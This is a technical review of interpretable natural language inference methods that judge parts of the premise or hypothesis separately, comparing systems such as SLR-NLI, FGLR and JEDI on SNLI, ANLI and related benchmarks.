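Three earlier systems also derived the label from judgments on parts of the hypothesis. Two of them used natural logic, a method of reasoning directly from the wording of sentences instead of translating them into formal symbols. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) applied it to single words.

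Their model assigns each hypothesis word one of seven relations to the matching word in the premise, such as "equivalent", "more general" or "mutually exclusive". For example, the premise might be "All animals outside are eating" and the hypothesis "All cats outside are playing". "Animals" is more general than "cats", and a statement about all animals also holds for all cats, so replacing "animals" with "cats" keeps the sentence true. "Eating" and "playing" are mutually exclusive. A fixed table combines the two relations and returns mutual exclusion, which counts as a contradiction.

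This model is also trained only on each example's label, so it can predict the right label from wrong relations, for instance by using only the first pair of words.

*Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) divides the hypothesis into short phrases rather than single words, which leaves fewer steps and fewer ways to reach a correct label through wrong ones. For each phrase, the language model GPT-2 predicts a relation using the premise, the phrase itself and the earlier part of the hypothesis. Training rewards sequences of relations that lead to the right label. When a sequence fails, the system tries to repair it using WordNet, a database of word meanings.

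They also tried hiding the earlier phrases, so that the model judged each phrase without the rest of the hypothesis. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.5% to 75.9%. They attribute the drop partly to the masking, which disrupts the structure GPT-2 learned in pretraining. SLR-NLI also hides the rest of the hypothesis, but without such a loss. This may be partly because its joined spans restore some of the context, and masking may also disrupt BERT less.

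In the third system, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, the unit is a pair of matching phrases, one from each sentence. If the premise is about several men who pull in a fishing net and the hypothesis is about one man holding the net, the system should pair "several men" with "one man" and find a contradiction. Phrases without a partner are paired with an empty placeholder. The model gives each pair k a probability for entailment, neutral and contradiction (Eₖ, Nₖ and Cₖ), and three formulas turn these into scores for the whole example:

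Entailment = (E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₖ)^(1/K), over all K pairs

Contradiction = the largest Cₖ among the matched pairs

Neutral = (the largest Nₖ) × (1 − Contradiction)

The system predicts the label with the highest score. These formulas are a soft version of the rules for a divided hypothesis, and because they are smooth, the system can learn from labels for whole examples.

Wu and colleagues also tested adding information about the full sentence to each phrase's representation. Three researchers labelled the phrases in 100 SNLI examples, and the team scored the model's agreement with those labels from 0 to 100. Using only the phrases, the model labelled 79.4% of whole examples correctly and scored 59.9 for agreement. Adding information about the full sentences raised accuracy to 87.6% but lowered agreement to 56.3. The team explains that the extra information lets the model predict the overall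 label at each phrase and bypass the reasoning about phrases.

In another test, they cut the sentences at random places, keeping the number of pieces the same. Accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.1%, but agreement fell from 56.0 to 44.9. When each unit's representation contains information about the whole sentence, poorly chosen units can make the explanation much worse while hardly affecting accuracy. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a system has divided the text sensibly.

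### Accuracy on SNLI and SICK

Stacey and colleagues compare all these systems with one whole-text baseline, a BERT model that scores 90.77%. On that comparison, the earlier systems are 9.6, 6.2 and 3.0 points behind, and SLR-NLI is 0.44 points behind. But the earlier systems used different encoders, so part of their deficit has nothing to do with units. The last two columns of this table compare each system with the closest ordinary classifier:

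| System | Unit | Accuracy in Stacey and colleagues' comparison | Closest ordinary classifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2020) | Word | 81.2% | ESIM, 88.0% | 6.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pair of phrases | 84.5% | Sentence-BERT, 91.4% | 3.8, for a later version at 87.6% |
| Feng and colleagues (2022) | Phrase | 87.8% | GPT-2, 89.5% | 1.7 |
| SLR-NLI | Span | 90.3% | BERT, 90.8% | 0.4 |

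Feng and colleagues (2020) built the word-level model on ESIM, an older network, because they wanted to study natural logic without the large-scale pretraining used in BERT and GPT-2. The 84.5% for Wu and colleagues comes from a version whose encoder stayed fixed during training. SLR-NLI still has the smallest gap under the fairer comparison, but its lead is smaller than in the original figures.

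Stacey and colleagues credit their advantage over Wu and colleagues to the way they train the span judgments. Wu and colleagues use one classifier with three classes, while SLR-NLI treats neutral and contradiction as separate yes-or-no tasks, each with its own attention layer. SLR-NLI also combines sentence and span losses, and it applies logical rules during training. The neutral layer skips contradiction examples, and the contradiction layer is trained to find nothing in neutral ones. The two systems differ in all these ways and in their encoders, so comparing them can't show how much each choice contributes.

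SNLI accuracy also doesn't measure what natural logic does well. Feng and colleagues' 2022 system scored 66.7% on MED, a test of how words such as "all" and "no" affect an inference, while GPT-2 scored 44.8%. On MoNLI, a similar test, the system scored 87.8% and GPT-2 scored 57.5%. SLR-NLI's rules have no step for such words, so the encoder has to handle them within a span.

The loss of 0.44 points amounts to about 43 SNLI test pairs. It probably understates how much dividing a hypothesis reduces accuracy, because most SNLI hypotheses contain only one fact.

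SLR-NLI came even closer to its baseline on SICK, scoring 85.43% to BERT's 85.52%. SICK contains about 10,000 pairs built from image captions and video descriptions, and many were made by slightly changing a sentence, such as by replacing a noun with a pronoun. Five earlier logic-based systems scored between 77.2% and 84.4%, and a sixth reached 90.3% with a method designed to bridge small differences between two sentences. Stacey and colleagues point out that this method would not work on SNLI, where the premise and hypothesis usually differ much more.

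### Small training sets

Stacey and colleagues expected that learning from spans would make better use of a small training set. They trained SLR-NLI and BERT on 100 or 1,000 examples and tested both on familiar and unfamiliar data. Each cell in the table gives BERT's accuracy, then SLR-NLI's, in percent. SNLI-hard consists of the SNLI test examples that a classifier gets wrong when given only the hypothesis.

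| Test data | 1,000 from SNLI | 100 from SNLI | 1,000 from SICK | 100 from SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 73.9 → 74.1 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 38.2 → 46.9 | 33.4 → 39.7 |
| SNLI-hard | 59.3 → 59.5 | 45.3 → 50.5 | 38.3 → 44.6 | 34.1 → 39.4 |
| MNLI matched | 48.5 → 54.8 | 34.8 → 42.5 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.4 → 39.3 |
| MNLI mismatched | 49.2 → 57.1 | 34.6 → 43.7 | 40.9 → 47.9 | 35.8 → 40.0 |
| SICK | 52.2 → 52.2 | 37.7 → 45.8 | 81.1 → 81.3 | 65.3 → 71.1 |
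| HANS | 50.3 → 50.0 | 50.3 → 50.0 | 53.2 → 50.6 | 50.0 → 50.7 |

When trained on 1,000 SNLI examples, SLR-NLI gained 6.3 points over BERT on matched MNLI and 7.9 on mismatched MNLI, but almost nothing elsewhere. The abstract of the published version gives these gains as 13% and 16%, relative to BERT's accuracy. With 100 examples, SLR-NLI also improved on familiar data.

In the SNLI columns, SLR-NLI was also trained on the e-SNLI highlights, while BERT had only the labels, so some of the gain may come from the highlights. The spans evidently help on their own too, because the models trained on 1,000 SICK examples, which have no highlights, still gained 6 to 9 points on SNLI and MNLI. With 100 SICK examples, the gains on MNLI were about 4 points and not statistically significant.

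Stacey and colleagues suggest that SLR-NLI relies less than BERT on biases in the training data, such as words that give away the label. The results on SNLI-hard do not fit this explanation well. If it were right, SLR-NLI should improve most over BERT on SNLI-hard, where such words don't help. When trained on 1,000 SNLI examples, it gained 0.3 points on SNLI-hard. When trained on 100, it gained 5 points on SNLI-hard but 9 on the full SNLI test set, so the gap between the two sets grew from 6 points to 10.

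SLR-NLI does not improve performance on HANS either. All scores are close to chance, and after training on 1,000 SICK examples, SLR-NLI scored 2.6 points below BERT. The researchers note that judging smaller spans does not help when the two texts share all their words. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" divides into "the doctor" and "paid the actor". The error is about who paid whom, but neither span contains both people.

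All these gains come from very small training sets. In the appendix, Stacey and colleagues compare SLR-NLI with three methods for reducing reliance on dataset biases, again with only 100 training examples. SLR-NLI scored 61.0% on SNLI and the other methods 47.7% to 49.4%. Their paper includes no test on unfamiliar data for a model trained on all of SNLI. Later results suggest that the advantage does not carry over to large training sets. Stacey and colleagues (2023) and Popovič and Färber both report that SLR-NLI, trained on the full ANLI dataset, scored below the ordinary encoder on unfamiliar data too.

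### Longer hypotheses

Stacey and colleagues (2022) warn that their method may work less well when hypotheses are longer. One reason is that longer hypotheses need more judgments, each of which requires BERT to process the premise again. A hypothesis with four basic spans needs nine judgments, and one with ten needs 27 (ten single spans, nine pairs and eight triples). When Stacey and colleagues (2023) trained SLR-NLI on ANLI, they had to leave out 0.02% of the training examples because of its memory requirements.

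Three neighbouring spans joined together also cover a smaller share of a longer text. If the first span introduces a person and the sixth describes what that person did, no single judgment includes both.

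## Dividing the premise into sentences or generated facts

SLR-NLI divides the hypothesis, so its explanations show which part of a claim fails, but the reader must still find the evidence in the premise. That is easy on SNLI, where the premise is a photo caption. In ANLI the hypothesis is a single sentence and the premise is a paragraph, so the premise is the more useful text to divide. SLR-NLI is also less accurate on ANLI than a model that classifies whole examples. When both were trained on ANLI with DeBERTa-base as the encoder, SLR-NLI scored 53.0% and the whole-example model scored 58.5%.

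Stacey and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on dividing the premise. They compared two units and two ways of preparing the model that judges them, which gives four systems:

| Unit | Ordinary NLI model applied to each unit | Model trained with the units |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence (3.0 per example) | SenAI | SenLR |
| Generated fact (4.7 per example) | FactAI | FGLR |

"AI" stands for atomic inference, "LR" for logical reasoning, and "FGLR" for Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning. All four systems use the rules for a divided premise, which default to neutral. SenAI and FactAI share the same model, an ordinary classifier trained on whole ANLI examples, so they differ only in the input it receives at test time.

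FGLR also receives a hypothesis-conditioned fact for every test example, while the other three systems receive nothing equivalent. A direct comparison of FGLR with SenLR therefore doesn't separate the effect of dividing the premise differently from the effect of adding this fact.

The researchers also rebuilt SENTLI, an earlier sentence-based system by Schuster and colleagues, with the same encoder and training data. They divided only the premise, because ANLI hypotheses are already single sentences.

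### Writing the facts

The fact lists came from text-curie-001, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. Its prompt contained four worked examples, then the premise and an instruction to list every fact explicitly known from it. Each ANLI premise is paired with several hypotheses, so one list can be used for all of them.

The researchers tried three remedies for facts missing from a list:

- They generated a second list, with different examples in the prompt, and joined it to the first.
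- They gave the language model its own list and asked for facts that were missing.
- They added a hypothesis-conditioned fact, by asking for one fact from the premise that would help to check the hypothesis.

The first list of facts about Marina Prior's album left out the singer. The second list named her, and asking for missing facts produced both her and the orchestra. Neither method produced a fact that combined the release date with the chart position, as the hypothesis-conditioned fact did.

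On validation data, which is set aside for choosing between designs, joining two lists gave 58.6%, extending a list gave 58.0%, and adding the hypothesis-conditioned fact gave 60.4%. The researchers attribute the weak result for extended lists to hallucinations, which are statements the premise does not support. Combining the hypothesis-conditioned fact with the other two remedies brought no further gain.

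Writing a fact for a particular hypothesis was harder than listing facts, so the researchers used a stronger model, text-davinci-003, for that step. They did this only for validation and test examples, because generating a separate fact for every training hypothesis would have cost much more. The language model might also have worded its facts differently for true and false hypotheses, and the classifier could then have learned to rely on the wording instead of making the inference.

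Sentences and ordinary facts divide the premise without regard to the hypothesis, so the classifier alone has to relate the two texts. To write a hypothesis-conditioned fact, the language model has to select the parts of the premise that matter and combine them if needed. That is already part of the inference, and the explanation doesn't show how the language model did it. The label still follows from the judgments by a fixed rule, but one of those judgments is about a statement that another model wrote using the hypothesis.

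### Training with the units

SenLR and FGLR learn from whole-example labels with the same attention layers and losses as SLR-NLI. The encoder processes one unit at a time with the full hypothesis. One layer detects contradictions, as before, and the other now detects entailments, because neutral has become the default. The label of the example sets the target y for each layer:

| Label of the example | Contradiction layer | Entailment layer |
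|---|---|---|
| Entailment | y = 0 | y = 1 |
| Neutral | y = 0 | y = 0 |
| Contradiction | y = 1 | Not trained on this example |

The researchers also tried a target of 0 for the entailment layer on contradiction examples, but accuracy fell slightly.

The total loss adds the unit losses of both layers to 0.9 times their whole-example losses. Removing the whole-example losses from FGLR lowered accuracy only from 60.7% to 60.5%, while removing the unit losses lowered it to 39.5%, not far above chance. The formulas suggest that this is because the rules at test time compare each score with 0.5, and only the unit loss ties the scores to that threshold. The whole-example loss uses the scores only as proportions of their sum, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

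An ordinary classifier learns from whole paragraphs, most of which contain something relevant to the hypothesis. FactAI then applies it to single statements, most of them irrelevant, which is a task it was not trained for. FGLR trains the model with the individual facts. For every neutral example, this training lowers the scores of facts that look relevant but neither entail nor contradict the hypothesis.

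### Accuracy on ANLI

The table gives accuracy in percent after training on ANLI, averaged over ten runs. The last row gives the accuracy of a model that always answers entailment.

| System | Unit | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeBERTa-base | None | 58.5 | 53.7 | 85.0 | 59.6 |
| SLR-NLI | Span of the hypothesis | 53.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 | 56.3 |
| SENTLI | Sentence | 57.7 | 52.3 | 82.0 | 60.7 |
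| SenAI | Sentence | 57.7 | 50.0 | 81.7 | 60.6 |
| SenLR | Sentence | 59.1 | 53.4 | 83.7 | 53.8 |
| FactAI | Generated fact | 54.9 | 46.6 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| FGLR | Generated fact | 60.7 | 49.1 | 80.8 | 70.7 |
| Always entailment | None | 33.4 | 39.2 | 52.7 | 43.7 |

On ANLI, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.0 points, so FGLR's 1.6-point lead over SenLR is unlikely to be luck, but differences of a few tenths of a point could be.

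With an ordinary NLI model, FactAI, which uses the smaller unit, scored 2.8 points below SenAI. Training with the units helped both, but it helped FactAI more. Part of FactAI's problem is that it finds contradictions where there are none. For example, one fact in the data is that the tennis player Judy Tegart Dalton was runner-up in ten tournaments, and the hypothesis is that she won more than nine titles. She could have lost ten finals and won ten others, but FactAI tends to label such pairs as contradictions.

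The researchers checked how much this matters by merging neutral and contradiction into one class. FactAI then scored 73.7% and FGLR 72.3%, reversing their order. Subtracting the three-label scores from these figures shows that FactAI correctly ruled out entailment but confused neutral with contradiction on 18.8% of examples, compared with 11.6% for FGLR. FGLR's entire advantage over FactAI on ANLI comes from making fewer of these errors.

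BERT-base, a weaker encoder, produced a similar ranking with smaller gaps. The ordinary classifier scored 48.1%, FactAI 48.0%, SenAI and SenLR 49.2% each, and FGLR 50.1%. Training with sentences brought no gain on ANLI in this case. With DeBERTa-large, FGLR scored slightly lower than the ordinary classifier, so its lead with BERT-base is not general.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Dividing the premise into facts (FGLR) did worse than dividing it into sentences (SenLR), by 4.3 points on ConTRoL and 2.9 on RTE. The ordinary classifier beat both systems on both datasets. With BERT-base, FGLR was again behind on ConTRoL, by 2.9 points, but it matched the ordinary classifier on RTE.

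The drop on ConTRoL is larger than it looks, because a model that always predicts entailment already gets 39.2%. The ordinary DeBERTa-base classifier exceeds that baseline by 14.5 points, FGLR by 9.9 and FactAI by 7.4, so FGLR loses about a third of the ordinary classifier's margin and FactAI loses about half.

ConTRoL's exam questions often need several sentences at once, but SenLR, which can't combine sentences, finished only 0.3 points behind the ordinary classifier. Either the ordinary classifier did little reasoning across sentences, or few of the questions it answered correctly required it. The inability to combine sentences therefore can't explain the extra loss for facts, which must have another source, such as details that the language model dropped or connections within a sentence that it broke up.

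The ConTRoL figures are also little evidence about long documents. The researchers removed every example whose premise reached 2,000 characters so that the ordinary classifier wouldn't have to truncate its input. That limit is roughly 330 words, well below the dataset's average of 452.

On WNLI, FactAI scored 15 points above the ordinary classifier, a difference of only about 11 examples. The scores come from WNLI's validation set of 71 examples, since the 43.7% for always answering entailment equals 31 of 71 and matches no count out of the 146 examples in the test set. The gain probably comes from WNLI's ambiguous pronouns rather than the size of the unit. Suppose the premise is "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large" and the hypothesis is "The trophy is too large". A language model that lists the facts in this premise will probably write "The trophy is too large",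 which already answers the question. The classifier then only has to match two nearly identical sentences.

The sentence systems receive the pronoun unresolved, and they scored between 54% and 61% on WNLI, close to the 56.3% for always answering non-entailment. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the facts for RTE and WNLI because OpenAI's older models were no longer available when the researchers added those datasets. The WNLI gain is better evidence of how well GPT-3.5-turbo resolves pronouns than of any benefit from smaller units.

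The researchers also trained the models on ConTRoL. The ordinary classifier learned nothing and predicted entailment every time, as did FactAI, which relies on it. FGLR did learn, scoring 47.8% on ConTRoL, 61.8% on RTE and 52.7% on WNLI, so its training method may work better on a small, difficult dataset. But the result is only weak support for the method, because the baseline never learned the task and FGLR scored higher on ConTRoL (49.1%) when trained on ANLI.

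### How much of the gain comes from facts

Stacey and colleagues conclude that facts outperform other units when the model trains with them and they are generated in several stages. Their ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, support a narrower claim. The table below compares different inputs under the same training method and gives the accuracy for each of ANLI's three rounds.

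| Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All of ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole premise, undivided | 72.5 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 59.3 |
| Sentences (SenLR) | 71.5 | 55.0 | 52.3 | 59.1 |
| One list of facts | 69.6 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Two lists of facts, joined | 69.9 | 55.4 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| One list of facts and a hypothesis-conditioned fact (FGLR) | 71.8 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 60.7 |

With no hypothesis-conditioned fact, accuracy falls slightly as the units get smaller, from 59.3% for the whole premise to 59.1% for sentences and 58.4% for facts. A second list of facts closes most of the gap to sentences, which suggests that facts did worse partly because single lists were incomplete. These four rows give no evidence that using facts improves accuracy over using sentences.

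SenLR scored 0.6 points above the ordinary classifier, but the same architecture with no division (the first row) scored 0.8 points above it, so SenLR's gain is not evidence that judging sentences separately improves accuracy. The gain could come from the separate yes-or-no layers or the different loss. It could also come from extra training, because the researchers found that FGLR worked slightly better when its encoder started from the parameters of the ordinary classifier, which had already been trained on ANLI. SenLR's result does support dividing a premise into sentences when an explanation is wanted, because doing so loses almost no accuracy on ANLI.

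FGLR's lead over the other interpretable systems is largest on round 3, and it seems to come mostly from the hypothesis-conditioned fact rather than from using facts in place of sentences. In the rows above, facts alone scored 52.4% on round 3 and sentences scored 52.3%. Adding the hypothesis-conditioned fact raised the score by 2.9 points, which is nearly all of FGLR's lead. Stacey and colleagues instead interpret the lead as a sign that facts help most on difficult examples.

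The extra fact and the training method contribute almost independently. Adding hypothesis-conditioned facts raised FactAI from 54.9% to 57.4% (2.5 points) and the trained model from 58.4% to 60.7% (2.3 points). Training with the facts added 3.5 points without the extra fact and 3.3 with it. FactAI with the extra fact still scored just below SenAI without one.

The paper doesn't report results for SenLR with a hypothesis-conditioned fact added to its sentences, or for the undivided premise with the same fact added. Those two comparisons would settle whether FGLR's lead comes from its units. In the closest attempt, the researchers appended generated facts to the ordinary classifier's input, but training failed and the model scored 33.4%, which is chance. A classifier that learned nothing can't show whether the facts contained useful information, so the failure doesn't support the researchers'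 view that the facts gave FGLR no unfair advantage over the ordinary classifier.

So FGLR's lead most likely comes from the stronger language model, which generated the relevant facts from the premise and hypothesis together. But accuracy was only 42.8% when the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo judge the facts, with two examples in its prompt, which counts against the idea that a language model could have done the whole task. Selecting relevant information and judging single facts are evidently different skills, at least for models of that period.

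### When no single fact is enough

The researchers reviewed FGLR's facts for 100 validation examples and found that in 21% of cases no single fact implied the entire hypothesis. The figure was 46% without the hypothesis-conditioned facts. These percentages presumably refer to entailed hypotheses, since no fact should imply a neutral or contradicted one.

Some of the gaps are subtle. For example, one hypothesis is that Shostakovich may have lied about his life in his book, and the relevant fact is that some people consider the book *Testimony* a fabrication. The full premise identifies *Testimony* as Shostakovich's book, but the fact does not, so someone reading only the fact would have to guess the connection.

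A rough calculation shows how much these gaps could lower accuracy. About a third of ANLI examples are entailments. Without the extra fact, a judge that never accepted an insufficient fact would miss 46% of these entailments, or about 15% of all examples, limiting its accuracy to 85%. With the extra fact, the limit would be about 93%. Both limits are far above FGLR's accuracy of 60.7%, so most of its errors have other causes.

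The gaps probably hurt FGLR more during training, when it has no hypothesis-conditioned facts. For every entailed hypothesis, the unit loss pushes at least one fact towards a score of 1. If training lists resemble the lists in the review, nearly half of those examples train the model to accept a fact that does not imply the hypothesis. This fits the researchers' observation that FGLR often predicts entailment from a fact that only makes the hypothesis likely, while FactAI, which never trained on fact lists, does so much less. This training effect would also explain why FactAI did better once neutral and contradiction counted as one class.

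Sentences with unresolved pronouns have a version of the same problem. The paper includes no similar review for SenLR, so the two rates can't be compared.

### What generated facts cost

Generating the facts cost about 400 US dollars, which the researchers give as their reason for concentrating on ANLI. FGLR still needs a language model to classify each new example, with one call for the list of facts and another for each hypothesis. Its encoder then judges five or six facts. SenLR needs only a program that splits text into sentences, and its encoder makes about three judgments.

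Such a system is also hard to reproduce because it depends on a commercial model. FGLR switched to GPT-3.5-turbo for RTE and WNLI, so its results on unfamiliar data rely on facts produced by two different generations of model.

Hallucinated facts are a more serious concern for the explanation. They are especially harmful under the contradiction rule, because a single invented fact that conflicts with the hypothesis decides the label regardless of the other facts. Popovič and Färber object that a generated fact has no fixed location in the premise, so readers have to search the text to check it, which becomes harder as documents get longer. Generated facts therefore need a kind of check that sentences taken from the premise do not. When Popovič and Färber reused the ANLI facts to train their own system, they had a model look for the words in the premise that supported each fact, and they discarded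 every fact for which it found none. A missing match does not prove a hallucination, since the model may have failed to recognise a paraphrase.

Generated facts can also mislead by leaving something out. One premise describes the Aberdeen Fortress Royal Engineers, a Scottish army unit that served on the Western Front in the First World War and became an air defence unit in the 1930s. The hypothesis is that it served in air defence in the First World War. FGLR predicted a contradiction based on a generated fact about the unit's conversion to air defence and its service in the Second World War. Stacey and colleagues count this judgment as correct. The label is right, but the fact does not quite justify it because it omits "in the 1930s", and without that date the unit could have served in air defence in both wars.

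These problems may be partly due to the age of the generator, text-curie-001. Current language models are far more capable and might write more complete lists with fewer errors. That would help the plain fact lists most and could change how they rank against sentences. Generating facts would still require a language model at test time.

### Large language models on ANLI

Stacey and colleagues also compared FGLR with large language models, using scores from another research group. FGLR scored 60.7%. When prompted with a few worked examples and reasoning steps, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 59.4%, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters 59.0%, and Mistral 7B 46.7%. But FGLR was trained on ANLI, while the language models were only prompted, and FGLR also relied on a language model for its facts. Still, matching models of that size with an interpretable classifier was a notable result in 2023.

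ANLI had been hard for language models from the start. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, every smaller version of the model performed at chance on ANLI, and the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result of the time on round 3. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still found ANLI challenging for the largest models it tested, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

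By 2025 the comparison had turned against encoders. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, trained language models on 10,000 SNLI examples and encoders on all of SNLI, then tested both on ANLI, which none of them had trained on. The table sets some of their results beside the earlier ones:

| Model | Preparation for the task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
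|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGLR with DeBERTa-base | Training on ANLI | 71.8 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Examples in the prompt | 68.5 | 54.4 | 55.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | Training on all of SNLI | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Training on 10,000 SNLI examples | 66.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Training on 10,000 SNLI examples | 72.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |

Without training on ANLI, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat FGLR on all three ANLI rounds. Training on SNLI probably lowered its accuracy there, since its average over six difficult datasets, including the three ANLI rounds, fell from 76.9% to 65.9% after that training. Stacey and colleagues (2025) conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness in NLI.

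Language models small enough to run on a single large graphics processor now do better than FGLR on round 3 of ANLI, the hardest round. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested several in *The ROI of Small Examples*. With no examples in the prompt, the largest Gemma 3 model had a macro-F1 score of 60.0, Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters 60.5 and Phi-4 61.5. With the best choice of examples, they reached 66.8, 64.1 and 63.9. FGLR's 55.3% is accuracy, so the comparison is not exact, but the two measures should differ little because ANLI's labels are balanced.

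Published ANLI scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest evidence is in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), which tests three GPT-5.6 models on MNLI examples that many people had labelled. Accuracy was 68% to 72% with the loosest requirement for annotator agreement and 98% to 100% with the strictest. These models therefore almost always give the right answer when people agree on it, and the accuracy that FGLR gained over other encoders in 2023 is no longer a reason to choose it. Its remaining advantage over a language model that labels the whole text is that a reader can see which judgments produced the label.

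## Extracting fact spans or tokens, and all four units compared

FGLR has to run a language model on every new text, and readers have to search the premise to check the facts it generates. Popovič and Färber avoid both problems by using fact spans, which keep the original wording. Their system, JEDI (Joint Encoder for Decomposition and Inference), finds these spans in the premise and classifies them in a single encoder pass.

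They suspected that facts help because the rules then apply to clearly defined units of meaning, and that this doesn't require a language model to rewrite the text. To test this, they also built one version that judges sentences and another that judges tokens. Together with the results for SenLR, SLR-NLI and FGLR, their experiments cover all four units with the same encoders and training examples from the same source, ANLI.

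### Highlights made from known labels

JEDI learns from two kinds of spans marked in the training premises. Fact spans cover every fact, relevant or not, while salient spans cover only the passages that decide the label. ANLI has neither, so the researchers had to create both.

Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model, produced the salient spans. Its prompt contained the premise, the hypothesis and a request that depended on the correct label. For an entailment, the request was to highlight passages that support the hypothesis, and for a contradiction, passages that contradict it. The model therefore only had to find evidence for a known answer. In the prompt's example, the premise describes the trolleybus system of Parma, the hypothesis is that it has over two urban routes, and the highlight is "the system presently comprises four urban routes". Neutral examples have no highlights, because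 no passage determines whether the hypothesis is true.

The researchers chose this model and prompt after trying 15 language models and 20 prompt templates on 100 hand-marked examples. They measured agreement by dividing the amount of text marked by both the person and the model by the amount marked by either. The best combination reached 69%, and *ERASER* treats anything above 50% as good agreement. Because the researchers used the same 100 examples to choose the combination, agreement is probably a little lower on the rest of the data.

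The resulting corpus, SYRP (Synthetic Rationales for Premises), has highlights for 991,628 examples from eight datasets. In ANLI, the highlights cover 19% of the premise on average, in one or two passages of about eight words. In e-SNLI, where the premise is a photo caption, they cover 61%, so dividing the premise would narrow down the evidence much less.

Some labels depend on two passages together. In the example in Popovič and Färber's prompt for contradictions, the hypothesis is that the outlaw Jesse James fought as a guerrilla on the Union side in the American Civil War. The highlighted phrases are "pro-Confederate guerrilla" and "Jesse James was among the guerrillas". Neither phrase alone contradicts the hypothesis. A model that learns to label each as a contradiction has to draw on the surrounding text, and a reader who sees only one of them will not understand the label.

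### From generated facts to fact spans

To extract fact spans, the researchers first trained a token classifier, SYRP-FT, on the highlights. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it labels every premise token as entailing, contradicting or neutral. They then replaced the hypothesis with each fact that Stacey and colleagues (2023) had generated for ANLI, and joined the tokens the classifier marked as support into a span. For example, the fact about the 1988 sale of the Ottawa Sun maps to the clause that ends "Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988".

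SYRP-FT's very poor later results on HANS don't necessarily make these spans unreliable, because locating a generated fact in the premise is an easier task. Most generated facts repeat the premise in nearly the same words, so even crude word matching would find the right place. Discarding facts without a match can't remove every hallucination, because an invented fact that reuses words from the premise would also match. Such an error does less damage in JEDI than in FGLR, because JEDI is trained only on where the span begins and ends, not on the invented wording.

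### One pass through the encoder

JEDI classifies an example in five steps:

1. The encoder reads the premise and hypothesis together, with one marker at the start and another after the premise. It returns a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and marker. JEDI discards the vectors of the hypothesis tokens, but the remaining vectors still carry information about the hypothesis because the encoder processed both texts together.
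2. A global classification uses the vectors of the two markers to predict a label for the whole example. If the prediction is neutral, JEDI returns neutral and stops.
3. Otherwise, JEDI estimates for each premise token whether a fact starts there. It pairs the likely starts with possible end tokens and estimates whether each pair encloses a fact.
4. It classifies each extracted span as entailing, contradicting or neutral.
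5. It returns contradiction if the global prediction was contradiction and at least one span contradicts the hypothesis. It returns entailment if the global prediction was entailment and at least one span entails the hypothesis. In all other cases it returns neutral.

Looking for likely start tokens first leaves far fewer spans to check. A premise of 80 tokens has 3,240 possible spans, but if only six tokens are likely starts, at most 480 start-end pairs remain.

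The global step and the span step use the same kind of classifier. Let c be the vector of the first marker and s the vector of the second one after a tanh function has limited its values to between −1 and 1. JEDI cuts both into k groups of equal size and computes, for each label x,

P(x) = σ(Σₘ cₘᵀ Wₓₘ sₘ + bₓ)

where m runs over the k groups. Each matrix Wₓₘ holds learned weights for combining the numbers in group m of the two vectors. Comparing the full vectors would take d² weights per label for vectors of length d, and the groups reduce this to d²/k.

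To classify the span from token i to token j, JEDI replaces s with a vector computed from eᵢ and eⱼ, the vectors of the span's first and last tokens. The words in between affect the result only through their influence on those two vectors in the encoder.

The targets for the spans depend on the label of the example:

| Label of the example | Salient spans | Other spans |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Neutral |
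| Neutral | None exist | Neutral |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Not trained |

The last cell specifies no training because other facts in a contradicting premise may agree with the hypothesis. A fact span counts as salient if it contains a salient span. Training also adds 50 random spans per example, so that the model trains on badly chosen spans as well as good ones. JEDI learns directly from the highlights which units matter, whereas SLR-NLI and FGLR had to infer this from whole-example labels.

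### What the global step does

The global step limits the damage from errors that accumulate over many units. A false alarm on one span has no effect unless the global prediction makes the same mistake. Popovič and Färber tested its contribution with DeBERTa-large:

| Version of JEDI | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.6 | 76.9 |
| Global step alone, no spans | 68.2 | 80.1 |
| Spans alone, no global step | 59.7 | 73.3 |
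| Complete, with a standard loss | 65.3 | 74.5 |

In the last row, the standard loss replaces one designed for tasks where most units belong to a single class, such as this one, where most spans are neutral.

The global step alone is as accurate on ANLI as an ordinary classifier (68.1%), so learning to extract spans doesn't harm the encoder. Requiring a span to agree with the global label lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. JEDI's final label is always either the global label or neutral, so if both figures come from the same trained networks, the loss must come from examples where the global step correctly predicted entailment or contradiction but no span confirmed it.

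The rule also weakens the link between spans and label. In FGLR, one contradicting fact always makes the label contradiction, but in JEDI a contradicting span doesn't change the label if the global prediction is entailment and another span entails the hypothesis. The global step may also label an example neutral before JEDI extracts any spans, in which case no span explains the label. A diagram in an earlier draft by Popovič and Färber shows a slightly different rule, in which the global step only separates neutral examples from the rest and the spans decide between entailment and contradiction.

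### Results on one encoder

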